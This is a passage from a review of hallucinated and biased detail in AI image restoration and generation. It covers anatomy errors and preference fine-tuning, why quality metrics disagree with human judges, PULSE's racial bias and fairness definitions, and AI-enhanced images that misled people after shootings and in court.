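The judge has instructions to ignore slight blur, artistic stylisation and people in the background, and to pass a picture if in doubt. Eleven people judged the same benchmark. The table gives the share of pictures with an anatomical error, before and after Li and colleagues fine-tuned each model:

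| Model | AI judge, before | People, before | AI judge, after | People, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 41.7% | 45.2% | 28.9% | 26.8% |
| SDXL | 87.3% | 97.5% | 76.4% | 85.7% |

The AI judge's verdicts matched people's in 82% of cases, counting both these pass-or-fail decisions and comparisons between pairs of pictures. The AI's and people's verdicts give different error rates, but both show that FLUX makes far fewer errors than SDXL and that fine-tuning helped both models.

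The error rates depend heavily on the prompts. On 1,250 descriptions of acrobatics, dance, drama and similar scenes from an independent collection, the judge found errors in 22.3% of FLUX's pictures, about half the rate on the benchmark. The rates also don't measure severity, since a picture with one bad finger counts as much as a picture of someone with three arms. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so these figures can't be taken as defect rates for the image generators of 2026.

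### Feedback aimed at a single defect

The fine-tuning experiments of Li and colleagues provide direct evidence on whether feedback reduces artifacts. An ordinary preference pair consists of two independent images for the same prompt, which may differ in lighting, composition and style as well as anatomy. If the better-lit image is preferred despite a hand with six fingers, training on that pair teaches the model to favor the malformed hand.

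Li and colleagues instead generated pictures of people and had annotators remove those with implausible anatomy. Software then damaged a copy of each remaining picture, either by redrawing one body part with an error or by altering the skeleton that determines the pose and generating the picture again. Eleven annotators screened about 25,000 of these pairs and kept the 10,652 in which the original was sound, the error in the copy was clearly visible, and little else had changed.

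The researchers trained FLUX on different kinds of picture pairs using direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred picture relative to the rejected one. They kept the prompts and the number of pairs the same. Pairs of independent pictures ranked by a reward model lowered the error rate only from 41.7% to 41.5%. Pairs of the best and worst pictures from a larger pool lowered it to 37.1%, and pairs in which one picture was a copy of the other with a single damaged region lowered it to 29.3%. Fine-tuning on just the good pictures left it at 39.1%, so most of the improvement came from the contrast between a correct body and a faulty one.

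Preference training can therefore reduce a specific artifact, as the claim by Cai and colleagues would predict, but training on general preferences barely improved FLUX's anatomy. The comparison is limited because a reward model, rather than people, ranked the ordinary pairs, and the error rates come from the AI judge. Ordinary pairs helped somewhat more with SDXL, which started with many more errors, lowering its error rate from 87.3% to 82.3%.

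Training on the targeted pairs lowered FLUX's score on HPSv3, an automatic predictor of human preference, from 10.31 to 9.68. To prevent this, Li and colleagues changed the training objective in two ways. They weighted errors inside the damaged region eleven times as heavily as errors elsewhere, and they stopped rewarding the model for separating the two pictures in a pair beyond a set margin. With both changes, HPSv3 recovered to 10.36, and the error rate fell slightly further, from 29.3% to 28.9%. The margin was mainly responsible for the recovery, because regional weighting alone left HPSv3 at 9.72.

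When the original model had badly deformed a large part of the body, fine-tuning separated some of the fused fingers but often left the anatomy implausible. The tuned models also sometimes drew plausible hands that made the wrong gesture or held up the wrong number of fingers.

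## Why automatic quality scores disagree with people

Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers mostly compare restoration models by automatic scores. The scores also affect the models, because developers tend to keep the version that scores best, and some put a score into the training objective as a substitute for people's ratings.

Viewers can like two methods about equally even when their automatic scores differ greatly. *Exploring Real-Time Super-Resolution* (Bogatyrev, Abud and colleagues, 2026) reports a preference study of enlarged streaming video with more than 3,800 participants. Bicubic enlargement had a PSNR of 30.3 dB. A neural network that the researchers had tuned on such video had 37.6 dB, which means less than a fifth of the squared error. Their preference scores were almost the same, at 2.44 for bicubic enlargement and 2.43 for the network.

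### How the scores are computed

PSNR is the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale, so it treats every pixel separately. SSIM, short for structural similarity, compares small windows of the output $\hat{x}$ with the same windows of the reference $x$:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,\hat{x})=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{\hat{x}}+C_1)(2\sigma_{x\hat{x}}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{\hat{x}}^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{\hat{x}}^2+C_2)}$$

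Here $\mu$ is the average brightness in a window and $\sigma^2$ its variance. The covariance $\sigma_{x\hat{x}}$ is high when the output is bright and dark in the same places as the reference. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

SSIM can still be higher for a blurred texture than for a realistic one. Suppose a window of grass has a brightness variance of 100, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, where $C_2$ is normally 58.5. A restoration with the same variance, but with the blades in unrelated positions, has a covariance with the original of about 0. If its average brightness is right, its SSIM is $58.5/(100+100+58.5)$, or 0.23. A flat green patch of the same brightness has no variance, so its SSIM is $58.5/(100+58.5)$, or 0.37.

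LPIPS is a feature loss. It measures the weighted difference between the features that a neural network extracts from two images, so a lower value means the images are more similar. Some features respond to grassy texture regardless of where each blade lies, so realistic grass can get a better LPIPS score than a flat patch.

No-reference metrics judge the output alone. NIQE does this without any human ratings. Software measures how brightness varies between neighbouring pixels in a collection of good photographs, and summarises the measurements by their mean $\nu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. It then does the same for patches of the image under test, which gives $\hat{\nu}$ and $\hat{\Sigma}$, and calculates the distance between the two summaries:

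$$\text{NIQE}=\sqrt{(\nu-\hat{\nu})^{\top}\Big(\tfrac{\Sigma+\hat{\Sigma}}{2}\Big)^{-1}(\nu-\hat{\nu})}$$

MUSIQ and DeQA-Score are neural networks trained to predict people's ratings of image quality. CLIP-IQA measures whether an image matches a phrase like "good photo" better than one like "bad photo".

### Rank correlation

To check a score against people, researchers usually ask whether both put the same images in the same order. Spearman's rank correlation is

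$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of images and $d_i$ the difference between image $i$'s two ranks. Suppose people rank four restorations A, B, C, D, and a metric ranks them B, A, D, C. Every image is off by one place, so the sum is 4 and $\rho$ is $1-24/60$, or 0.6. If the metric reversed the whole order, $\rho$ would be −1. For scores like LPIPS, where lower is better, the figures below have the sign reversed, so a positive correlation always means agreement.

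### Asking which image looks better

Su and colleagues took 312 photographs from five standard test sets and enlarged the low-resolution versions fourfold with seven models, three of which use diffusion. With the references included, this gave 2,496 images. In a dark room with a calibrated monitor, participants chose the version with better perceptual quality from each pair. At least 15 people judged each pair. The researchers converted the choices into a score for every version, calculated each metric's rank correlation with those scores separately for each photograph, and averaged the results over each test set:

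| Score | DIV2K | RealSR | DRealSR | Set5 and Set14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | −0.079 | −0.116 | −0.355 | −0.204 |
| SSIM | −0.348 | −0.220 | −0.354 | −0.321 |
| LPIPS | 0.415 | 0.008 | −0.141 | 0.282 |
| DISTS | 0.610 | 0.048 | −0.102 | 0.403 |
| NIQE | 0.516 | 0.263 | 0.240 | 0.578 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.593 | 0.377 | 0.268 | 0.642 |
| DeQA-Score | 0.613 | 0.452 | 0.437 | 0.699 |
| RQI (proposed by Su and colleagues) | 0.744 | 0.504 | 0.529 | 0.664 |

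PSNR and SSIM correlate negatively with human preference on every test set. On DRealSR, the output with the highest PSNR was people's favourite for only 1% of the photographs, while a random choice among the seven models would match their favourite about 14% of the time.

Su and colleagues attribute this disagreement to pixel errors favouring averages. The problem affects almost every photograph, which would explain why the two scores do badly everywhere.

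They blame the failures of LPIPS and DISTS on mediocre reference photographs, particularly in RealSR. They suggest that the very large images in DRealSR also make comparison harder. Poor references can't be the whole story, though. In Set5 and Set14, people liked some model's output better than the reference for more than half of the photographs, and LPIPS still reached 0.282 there, well above its result on RealSR. (These two sets contain 19 photographs at most, so the figure is imprecise.)

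No-reference metrics do better overall, but they can't detect a changed letter. In one example, CLIP-IQA misjudged two restorations of lettering for this reason. Su and colleagues think such changes have little effect on the averages because they affect only some photographs. The study may also understate this weakness, because participants compared two outputs without a labelled reference and could have missed a believable wrong letter too.

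Participants did react to invented details that looked wrong. In one RealSR photograph, SeeSR turned a white cloud into a seagull's wing, and the error strongly affected people's choices even though it covered a small area.

### Older models and newer ones

Su and colleagues also ran the metrics on three existing collections of rated super-resolution images, and PSNR agreed with people much better on the two older ones. On BSD-SR, from 2017, the rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.945 for PSNR and 0.949 for SSIM. On QADS, from 2019, it was 0.727 for PSNR and 0.927 for SSIM. On SRIQA-Bench, from 2025, it was −0.346 for PSNR and −0.282 for SSIM.

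BSD-SR and QADS include no diffusion models, while SRIQA-Bench includes five. Older models differ mostly in how much they blur, so the output with less error is usually also the sharper one. A model that invents texture produces output that is sharper but has more error. The older collections also mix several enlargement factors. An image enlarged eightfold looks worse and has more error than one enlarged twofold, so almost any metric can rank the two correctly.

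Su and colleagues also point out that researchers designed most metrics to detect obvious damage. The best current models differ only slightly, so these metrics may be useless for choosing between two good photographs.

### An index that allows for poor references

RQI, the Relative Quality Index, starts from existing collections in which people have rated many damaged versions of the same photograph. In ordinary training, a metric learns to compare each damaged version with the pristine original. Su and colleagues instead let any version serve as the reference and train the network to predict the difference between the two ratings:

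$$f(I_i, I_j)\approx q_i-q_j$$

$I_i$ is the image under test, $I_j$ is the image used as the reference, and $q_i$ and $q_j$ are their average ratings. If the reference is rated 3.0 and the output 3.8, the target is +0.8, and swapping the images makes it −0.8. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS give the same result in either order, so they can't show that an output is better than its reference. Pairing every version with every other also produces many examples of small differences.

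The researchers tried this with three networks and three training collections, and tested each combination on four sets of their own preference data. The new training raised the correlation in 32 of the 36 cases. For MANIQA, the best network, it rose from 0.624 to 0.744 on DIV2K and from 0.372 to 0.529 on DRealSR. The network and the ratings stayed the same, so the gain comes from how the researchers paired the images.

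RQI scores are comparable only between outputs that share a reference. Su and colleagues also acknowledge that the index measures how good restored texture looks, not whether it is correct. They added the index to the training loss of three super-resolution models, but evaluated the results with other automatic scores and example pictures, which doesn't show that people would prefer them.

### Asking what the model invented

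The 200 participants in *VHA* instead rated hallucination in 540 restorations, with the reference in view. They were told to ignore differences only in sharpness or noise.

PSNR had a rank correlation of 0.162 with these ratings, LPIPS 0.083, SSIM 0.010 and MUSIQ −0.008. None of these scores is much use for finding hallucinations, although the correlations for PSNR and SSIM are no longer negative. The best existing measure, with a correlation of 0.282, was the distance between features from CLIP, a network that was trained to match images with captions and therefore responds to what a picture shows.

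VHA's question-and-answer method reached a correlation of 0.62 but needs about 101 seconds per pair of images, so the researchers trained a much smaller network, VHA+, to predict its scores. VHA+ takes 17 milliseconds and reached a correlation of 0.659, although its training included no human ratings.

The question-and-answer method also suggests why the usual metrics fail. Most of them correlate more strongly with its answers about colour, edges and texture than with those about scenes, objects and lettering, which mattered more to the participants.

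*Hallucination Score* contains a similar comparison for four models, but with ratings from the language model GPT-4o instead of people. Squared error correlated with these ratings at 0.25, so outputs with less error tended to have less hallucination. MUSIQ correlated at −0.23, so outputs with higher MUSIQ scores tended to have more. The MUSIQ correlation was negative for each of the four models, from −0.10 for Swin2SR to −0.26 for PASD.

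Part of this pattern arises because GPT-4o was told to ignore blur, and blurred outputs tend to have low squared error and low MUSIQ scores.

Whether a metric agrees with people thus seems to depend on what they are judging. PSNR disagreed with people's choices of which image looked better, but agreed weakly with their ratings when they looked for invented content. A developer who wants attractive pictures and one who wants accurate pictures could need the same score to rank the same two outputs in opposite orders.

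### Other reasons why the sign changes

These studies differ in more than the question they asked. *DISRQAD* (Kukuzei, Borisov and colleagues, 2026) also asked about quality, and found that PSNR correlated positively with the ratings. It collected more than 205,000 ratings of 14,000 outputs from ten models that use diffusion or similar priors and four older models that don't. Raters scored each output on a five-step scale from "very poor" to "excellent", without seeing the input or the reference. PSNR's correlation with the average ratings was 0.630 for the four older models and 0.257 for the other ten.

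The correlations in the table below all cover a study's outputs taken together, without separating them by photograph:

| Score | Quality, rated by people (Kukuzei and colleagues, diffusion outputs) | Hallucination, rated by people (*VHA*) | Hallucination, rated by GPT-4o (*Hallucination Score*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR or squared error | 0.257 | 0.162 | 0.25 |
| SSIM | 0.271 | 0.010 | 0.22 |
| LPIPS | 0.282 | 0.083 | 0.17 |
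| MUSIQ | 0.273 | −0.008 | −0.23 |

The results for MUSIQ are consistent with the idea that whether a metric correlates positively or negatively with human ratings depends on what people are asked to rate. MUSIQ scores match human ratings of quality but are useless or misleading as a guide to hallucination. PSNR's correlation with human ratings hardly changes between the two questions, so its negative correlations in the study by Su and colleagues must be partly due to their method, which compares versions of one photograph at a time.

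PSNR can correlate negatively with human ratings within each photograph but positively across photographs. Suppose every model restores a plain wall well, with a PSNR around 35 dB and good ratings, and a leafy tree badly, with a PSNR around 22 dB and poor ratings. If people prefer the sharper output for each photograph, and that output has the lower PSNR, the correlation within each photograph is negative. The correlation across both photographs is still positive, because the wall outputs have higher PSNRs and better ratings than the tree outputs. On SRIQA-Bench, PSNR's correlation with human ratings is −0.346 when calculated within each photograph and then averaged, but 0.078 when calculated over all outputs at once. The correlation within photographs is the relevant one for choosing between models, since every model has to restore the same photographs.

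None of these studies asked people both questions about the same outputs. The studies also used different photographs and models, so the choice of question probably affects the results, but its effect has not yet been measured separately.

Kukuzei and colleagues tested 51 versions of existing metrics, and the median correlation fell from 0.65 on the older models to 0.27 on the diffusion models. The best result on diffusion outputs was 0.431. Some of the fall may be due to diffusion outputs being closer in quality and so harder to rank. NIQE, which did fairly well in the study by Su and colleagues, scored −0.077.

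The researchers warn that their ratings measure how good an output looks, so an attractive image that misrepresents the scene may score highly. A metric could therefore match these ratings perfectly and still fail to detect any believable hallucinations.

They chose this design after a pilot with 50 outputs, in which people rated outputs alone, rated them beside the reference, or chose between pairs. Ratings of outputs alone matched the pairwise choices more closely than ratings made beside the reference did. The pilot is too small to settle much, but it suggests that people choosing between two restorations mostly judge appearance.

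How well a quality score agrees with viewers also depends on what the picture shows. Naderi, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *ICME 2025 Grand Challenge on Video Super-Resolution for Video Conferencing*, had viewers compare enlarged videos with their sources, using the same procedure for three kinds of content. PSNR's rank correlation with the ratings was −0.164 for general video, 0.077 for people talking to a camera, and 0.821 for recordings of computer screens. Each figure is based on only about ten methods, but the gap is very wide. Each letter in on-screen text usually has one correct form, and viewers who can see the source can tell when a letter is wrong.

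For the screen recordings, Naderi and colleagues ran text-recognition software over 210,000 characters per method instead of relying on general quality scores. The recognition errors made up half of the final score. Bicubic enlargement had an error rate of 56%. RealViFormer, a neural network that had tied for second on general video, had an error rate of 90%, and viewers gave it the lowest rating.

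## Harm from invented detail in faces, evidence and medical images

Someone who sharpens a blurred photograph of a stranger may mistake the new face for the real one, because they usually have no other picture to compare it with. Viewers of a screen recording, by contrast, can compare its letters with the source.

### Faces that match a blurred photograph

Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, presented a program that enlarges faces up to 64 times and doesn't learn from training pairs. It relies on StyleGAN, a network from Nvidia that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a realistic face, and searches for a list that satisfies

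$$\lVert DS(G(z)) - y\rVert \le \epsilon$$

Here $G(z)$ is the face StyleGAN generates, $DS$ shrinks it, $y$ is the blurred photograph and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. The search starts from a random face and changes it over 100 steps, each making the shrunken copy look more like $y$.

The true face meets this condition, but so do many others. When PULSE enlarges a face from 16 by 16 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024, each input pixel determines little more than the average colour of about 4,000 output pixels. Menon and colleagues show several visibly different faces that shrink to the same input.

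Forty people rated eightfold enlargements from 1 to 5, and PULSE averaged 3.60, compared with 3.74 for real photographs and 2.92 for the best competing method. On larger images, PULSE's faces had better NIQE scores than the photographs did. Neither the ratings nor NIQE measured whether the face belonged to the right person. Duke University, where the researchers worked, wrote in *Artificial intelligence makes blurry faces look more 60 times sharper* (Duke Today, 2020) that the portraits "might differ subtly from the real person".

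In June 2020 an easy-to-run version of the code appeared online. A user gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it returned a white man's face. It also turned pixelated photographs of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez into distinctly white faces, according to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020).

People could spot the error because they knew Obama's face. If the photograph had shown an unknown man, a rater would probably have given the output a good score, because it was a convincing portrait that matched the blurred input. PULSE used neither a pixel loss against a reference nor damaged training inputs, so the error must have come from the generative prior or from the way PULSE searched it. Researchers disagreed about which.

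### Data or method

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, responded that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". PULSE's creators also thought the bias probably came from StyleGAN's training photographs. The artist Mario Klingemann blamed PULSE's search method. He got more varied faces from the same StyleGAN model and pixelated photo of Obama when he started from different random points. Deborah Raji, who studies the accountability of AI developers, objected to treating the matter as a data problem, since nobody had tested the program properly on people of colour before its release. LeCun later acknowledged that AI bias has several causes.

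Menon and colleagues tested some of these explanations in a later version of their article. Different random starting points did not seem to help, which conflicts with Klingemann's result, though he showed only a few faces. They also checked whether PULSE failed to find a matching face more often for some groups. In a balanced collection of photographs, it succeeded for 79% of Black people, 83% of white people and 90% of Latino people. White people had the second-lowest rate of the seven groups, so failed searches don't explain the pattern. The success rate counts any face that shrinks correctly, including one of the wrong race. Menon and colleagues concluded that StyleGAN itself was the most likely source, and cited an earlier analysis in which 73% of its generated faces were white and 10% Black.

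*Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) reports a cleaner test, which ran PULSE on cats and dogs with a StyleGAN trained on 80% dogs and 20% cats. PULSE restored 80% of the cats as dogs, but only 2% of the dogs as cats. When the training proportions were reversed, it restored 98% of the dogs as cats and 1% of the cats as dogs. If the test photographs had the same mix as the original training data, the share of cats would fall from 20% in the inputs to about 6% in the outputs. The training data determined which animal was underrepresented in the outputs, and PULSE made the imbalance much worse.

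Bayes' rule explains how this can happen. Suppose a cat is twice as likely as a dog to produce a particular blurred photograph $y$, and that no photograph is ever clearer evidence of a cat than this. With 80% dogs in the population,

$$P(\text{dog}\mid y)=\frac{0.8\times 1}{0.8\times 1+0.2\times 2}=\tfrac{2}{3}$$

A program that always returns the more probable animal will be right 80% of the time but will never return a cat, because even the most cat-like photograph is more likely to show a dog.

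### Definitions of fairness in restoration

Jalal and colleagues recommend posterior sampling, which picks a candidate image at random according to its probability given the input. They also define fairness in several ways. *Representation demographic parity* requires members of every group to be equally likely to be restored as members of their own group. *Proportional representation* requires each group to make up the same share of the outputs as of the originals, and a stricter version requires this separately for every possible input.

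An extreme case makes the conflict between these definitions easy to see. Let the input be so blurred that it contains no information about the species:

| Program | Cats restored as cats | Dogs restored as dogs | Cats among outputs | Correct species overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns a dog | 0% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Posterior sampling | 20% | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| Tosses a fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

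Posterior sampling achieves proportional representation and the coin toss achieves parity. Jalal and colleagues proved that no program can achieve both if one group is a majority and the input can't fully separate it from the others.

Parity also depends on how people define the groups. If long-haired and short-haired cats count as separate groups, parity for the blank input means returning a long-haired cat, a short-haired cat and a dog a third of the time each. Cats are then reconstructed as cats two thirds of the time, while dogs are reconstructed as dogs only a third of the time. The researchers proved the same result for racial categories, where Asian people might count as one group or as several. Posterior sampling is the only method that meets the stricter form of proportional representation however people divide the population.

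It still restores 80% of the cats in this example as dogs. Users who belong to a minority are more likely to see someone like themselves, and Jalal and colleagues suggest that dissatisfied users run the program again. That may be acceptable for a profile picture, but when the purpose is to identify a suspect, choosing among random faces until one looks right adds only the user's guess to the model's output.

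Ohayon, Elad and Michaeli (2024), in *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration*, object that counting correct group membership hides other failures. A program that restored every woman as the same woman, and men with their natural variety, could satisfy parity perfectly. They compare distributions instead:

$$\text{GPI}(a)=d\big(p_{X\mid a},\,p_{\hat X\mid a}\big)$$

The group perceptual index (GPI) is the distance between a group's original images and their restorations. By this measure, a restoration method is fair if the index is equal for all groups. In a test on enlarged faces, restorations of older people, Asian or non-Asian, almost never fell within the right group. The two groups therefore appeared to be treated equally under parity, which compares those rates, but the GPI showed that the non-Asian group did better.

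Their theorems also limit what realism can achieve. If a model's outputs as a whole have exactly the natural distribution, and there are only two groups, their bound implies that

$$P(a_1)\,\text{GPI}(a_1)=P(a_2)\,\text{GPI}(a_2)$$

when $d$ is the total variation distance. A minority that makes up 20% of the population therefore has an index four times as large as the majority's, unless both are zero. Posterior sampling in the table is an example, with 0.8 for cats and 0.2 for dogs. Perfect perceptual quality in Blau and Michaeli's sense can thus coexist with much worse results for a minority. Ohayon and colleagues also proved that sufficiently severe damage makes it impossible for every group's index to be zero.

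Neither approach protects an individual's identity. A program that gave every person the face of someone else from the same group would satisfy parity, and the index could be zero for every group.

Image editors sometimes change a person's apparent race even when given a clear portrait, so missing information doesn't explain all such errors. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) measures how often this happens. FLUX changed the apparent race of 18.5% of Indian people, 16.7% of Black people and 1.3% of white people. Two other editors, Step1X and Qwen, did so for at most 2% of white people but for 15% or more of at least one other group. Prompts that specified the subject's features reduced the changes for non-white people and made almost no difference for white people. A rater who saw the input could have caught these errors, so feedback might help.

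### Enhanced pictures after shootings

On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed the political activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. The next day the FBI released security-camera pictures of a person of interest. Users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, to enhance them, and the resulting images showed a different man. The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah reposted one of Grok's images, with its watermark, as a "much clearer image of the suspect", and later edited the post to note that AI seemed to have enhanced it.

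On 12 September, the authorities released a mugshot of the arrested suspect, Tyler Robinson. PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* describes how people on TikTok and X compared his chin, nose and lips with those in the altered picture and concluded that the police had the wrong man. The invented face misled them, because Robinson did match the FBI's original pictures.

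Some of the errors were visible without the mugshot. Grok had turned an American flag on the man's shirt into a white patch with random shapes. Viewers know what a flag looks like, so a badly drawn one is a reason to distrust the face as well. This check can't confirm that a face is accurate, because the model was trained on many images of flags and none of this man, so it could draw the flag correctly and still get his face wrong.

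After a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis on 7 January 2026, people asked Grok to remove the agent's mask. Similar unmasked pictures from unidentified tools spread on TikTok and Instagram, and one post drew over a million views. The name "Steve Grove" began to circulate, and strangers flooded the Facebook account of a Missouri gun shop owner with that name, according to Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (2026). Others targeted the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, who is also named Steve Grove. Court documents later identified the agent as someone else.

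It is unclear how the name became attached to the picture. Gizmodo suggests that people ran the fake face through facial-recognition software and got false matches, while CP24's *Here’s how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings* (2026) cites reports that the altered picture contributed to the false identification. Viewers could not have checked the unmasked face against the photograph, because the pixels of a mask contain almost no information about the mouth behind it, whereas a blurred face at least rules out some candidates. When Gizmodo's reporters asked Google's Gemini chatbot about one of the fakes, it answered that the picture was probably a real photograph.

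Later that month, federal agents in Minneapolis shot Alex Pretti, and a sharpened frame from a blurred video of the struggle spread online. *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti* (Thompson, 2026) shows the sharpened frame beside the original. In the sharpened frame, the kneeling officer has no head or hands. Another officer's hand, detailed enough to show a wedding ring, fills the space where the head should be, and a boot has become a lump of ice. Thousands of people shared the picture, including the former Sky News presenter Kay Burley (*AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online*, Full Fact, 2026). None of these reports identifies the tool.

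The officer's missing head is visible on a close look, but the more consequential error was much harder to see. Some viewers thought the picture showed a gun in Pretti's hand, but other videos established that an officer had already taken his gun by that moment. Federal and local authorities disagreed about this. The Homeland Security Secretary reportedly said that Pretti had been brandishing a gun, while local officials said that the agents fired after disarming him. Other users tried to match blurred footage to an official photograph of the weapon. Their tools produced a sharp gun that looked different from the real one, according to Giancarlo Fiorella of the investigative group Bellingcat.

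These cases are good evidence that invented detail can harm people, but weak evidence for the explanation by Cai and colleagues. Grok is a general chatbot that edits pictures on request, so its mistakes don't show what happens when a restoration model learns from image pairs without human feedback. Like SUPIR and SeeSR, though, it fills gaps from a generative prior. The request to "remove the mask" also contributed, because fulfilling it requires information that the camera never recorded. A model trained with human feedback to follow instructions and produce attractive pictures would probably comply anyway.

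### Enhanced video in court

Joshua Puloka faced three murder charges in Washington state over a 2021 shooting and argued self-defence. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on a phone. The defence wanted to show the jury a version sharpened with Topaz Video AI and then processed in Adobe's editing software.

The defence's expert, Brian Racherbaeumer, was a videographer and filmmaker with no forensic training. He testified that the tool added sharpness, definition and smoother edges. He did not know what videos its developers had trained it on or whether it used generative AI. According to Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*, the forensic video analyst Grant Fredericks testified for the prosecution that each enhanced frame had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original, and that objects had changed shape and colour. The software had also removed compression artifacts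 that analysts use to work out how a camera encoded each frame.

The pixel count is a weaker argument than it seems, because bicubic enlargement by the same factor also computes fifteen of every sixteen pixels. But bicubic enlargement uses a fixed formula, so another analyst can repeat the calculation, and it can't add a hand or a weapon. For small objects, Fredericks preferred an even simpler method, nearest-neighbour enlargement, which turns each recorded pixel into a larger block of the same colour.

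The court excluded the enhanced video on 29 March 2024. Under the *Frye* standard, a new scientific technique must be generally accepted in the relevant field. The judge held that this field was forensic video analysis, where analysts had neither reviewed nor accepted the tool, and not commercial video production, where such tools are common. The judge also found the video unreliable as expert evidence and more likely to mislead than to help, because the tool used opaque methods to show what the model "thinks" should be there. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* notes that the court was also concerned about a "trial within a trial" over the software.

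The court ruled on the method, so it did not have to decide whether any particular detail was false. Jurors would have struggled to judge that themselves. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), the prosecution's side argued that the enhanced version might look "more pleasing to the eye of a lay observer" while giving only an illusion of clarity. The defence called the alleged changes exaggerated. Jurors might well have chosen the enhanced video in a preference test.

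Jurors saw the original and convicted Puloka in May 2024, and he received a life sentence without parole. In *When AI Invents the Pixels*, Resch found no appeal court that had reversed the ruling and no published American decision approving generative enhancement as trial evidence. He also uses the uncertainty limit of Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues as a legal argument against such evidence.

The existence of a usable original counted against the enhanced video. In *Artificial . . . evidence?*, lawyers at the firm Duane Morris suggest that a court might decide differently if there were no alternative and an expert could explain the system. The first condition is troubling because a model must add the most detail when the recording is too poor to use alone.

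Proposed Rule 707 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence would apply the reliability test for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. After public comment, the responsible committee declined to recommend the rule in May 2026 and revised it for further study (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that speakers at expert panels on 15 October 2026 had trouble separating "AI-generated" material from ordinary uses of software. A sharpened video could fit either category. The rule would have changed little in a case like Puloka's, because the defence called an expert.

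A second American proposal, aimed at deepfakes, would make a party prove that disputed material is authentic once its opponent has shown signs of fabrication. It fits enhancement poorly because the underlying recording is real and the party may openly admit to using AI. Ontario's proposals fit better because they cover evidence that AI has "generated or modified". Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) lists duties to disclose the system, its training methods and the prompts. If an opponent challenges such evidence, the party offering it must show that its value as proof exceeds its prejudicial effect.

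### Medical scans

A false detail in a medical image can deceive even experts if it looks like normal anatomy. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, studied networks that convert one type of brain scan into another. An adversarial loss rewards outputs that resemble the scans in the target collection. If that collection contains only healthy brains, a tumour makes an output easy to recognise as artificial, so the network learns to remove it. The network also learns to add tumours if every brain in the collection has one. The researchers produced both errors by changing the proportion of tumours in the training data, and advised doctors not to interpret such images directly.

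This is the same problem as with the cats and dogs, but here it could affect a diagnosis. A doctor who saw only the converted scan would see a clean, natural-looking brain and have no reason to doubt it.

An MRI scanner takes its measurements one after another, so a scan is faster if the scanner skips most of them and a neural network fills in the rest. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider et al., 2021) describes a competition for such networks. The organisers held back the complete measurements for some brain scans so that they could compare each entry with the true image. The same team came first on SSIM, an automatic score, and in the radiologists' assessments. However, some entries contained invented structures, including a false blood vessel and what looked like a fold in the surface of the brain.

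These networks resemble the models that Cai and colleagues criticise more closely than Grok does, because they learned from incomplete and complete versions of the same scans. Relying on radiologists' preferences alone to correct them would be risky, because a false vessel looks like an ordinary one and only the complete scan shows that the patient doesn't have it. Feedback from radiologists who can see the complete scan could penalise such errors, but so could a loss that gives more weight to small, medically important structures.

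### Phone zoom

Phone cameras apply the same technique without users asking for it. In 2023 a Reddit user blurred a picture of the moon, displayed it on a monitor and photographed it with a Samsung phone. The phone's picture showed crater detail that was missing from the blurred image. Samsung said its software recognises the moon and uses AI to enhance the detail, but denied pasting in a stored image. The added craters can be roughly right because the same side of the moon always faces the earth, but software has no such fixed appearance to rely on when it fills in a stranger's face or a number plate.

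Google went further in August 2025 with the Pixel 10 Pro, whose Pro Res Zoom uses a generative model for magnifications of up to 100 times. Google said that the model does not process people, which avoids the most obvious way of repeating PULSE's failure with faces. The risk of invented detail remains for lettering, since a user may have zoomed in on a sign because it was too far away to read.

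## Sexual, violent and stereotyped images

A text-to-image model may add nudity that is not in the prompt or draw almost every scientist as a man. Improving image quality would not make these images less harmful.

### Training on the web

The web images used to train text-to-image models include pornography and gore. In 2023, researchers found images of suspected child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports that the dataset also contained hateful content and misogynistic stereotypes. A cleaned version followed, but widely used models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 had already been trained on earlier versions.

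The denoising loss has no term for harm. It penalizes an error in a picture of an assault as much as an error of the same size in a picture of a teapot, so training teaches the model to draw both.

Bayes' rule shows how a harmless word can then produce an unsafe picture. Let $p$ be the share of unsafe images in the training data, and suppose that a word is $k$ times as common in the captions of unsafe images as in those of safe ones. If a model has matched its training data perfectly, a prompt consisting of that word gives an unsafe picture with probability

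$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{word})=\frac{kp}{kp+1-p}$$

With 1.2% unsafe images, the probability is 38% for $k=50$, compared with 1.2% for a word that is equally common in both kinds of caption.

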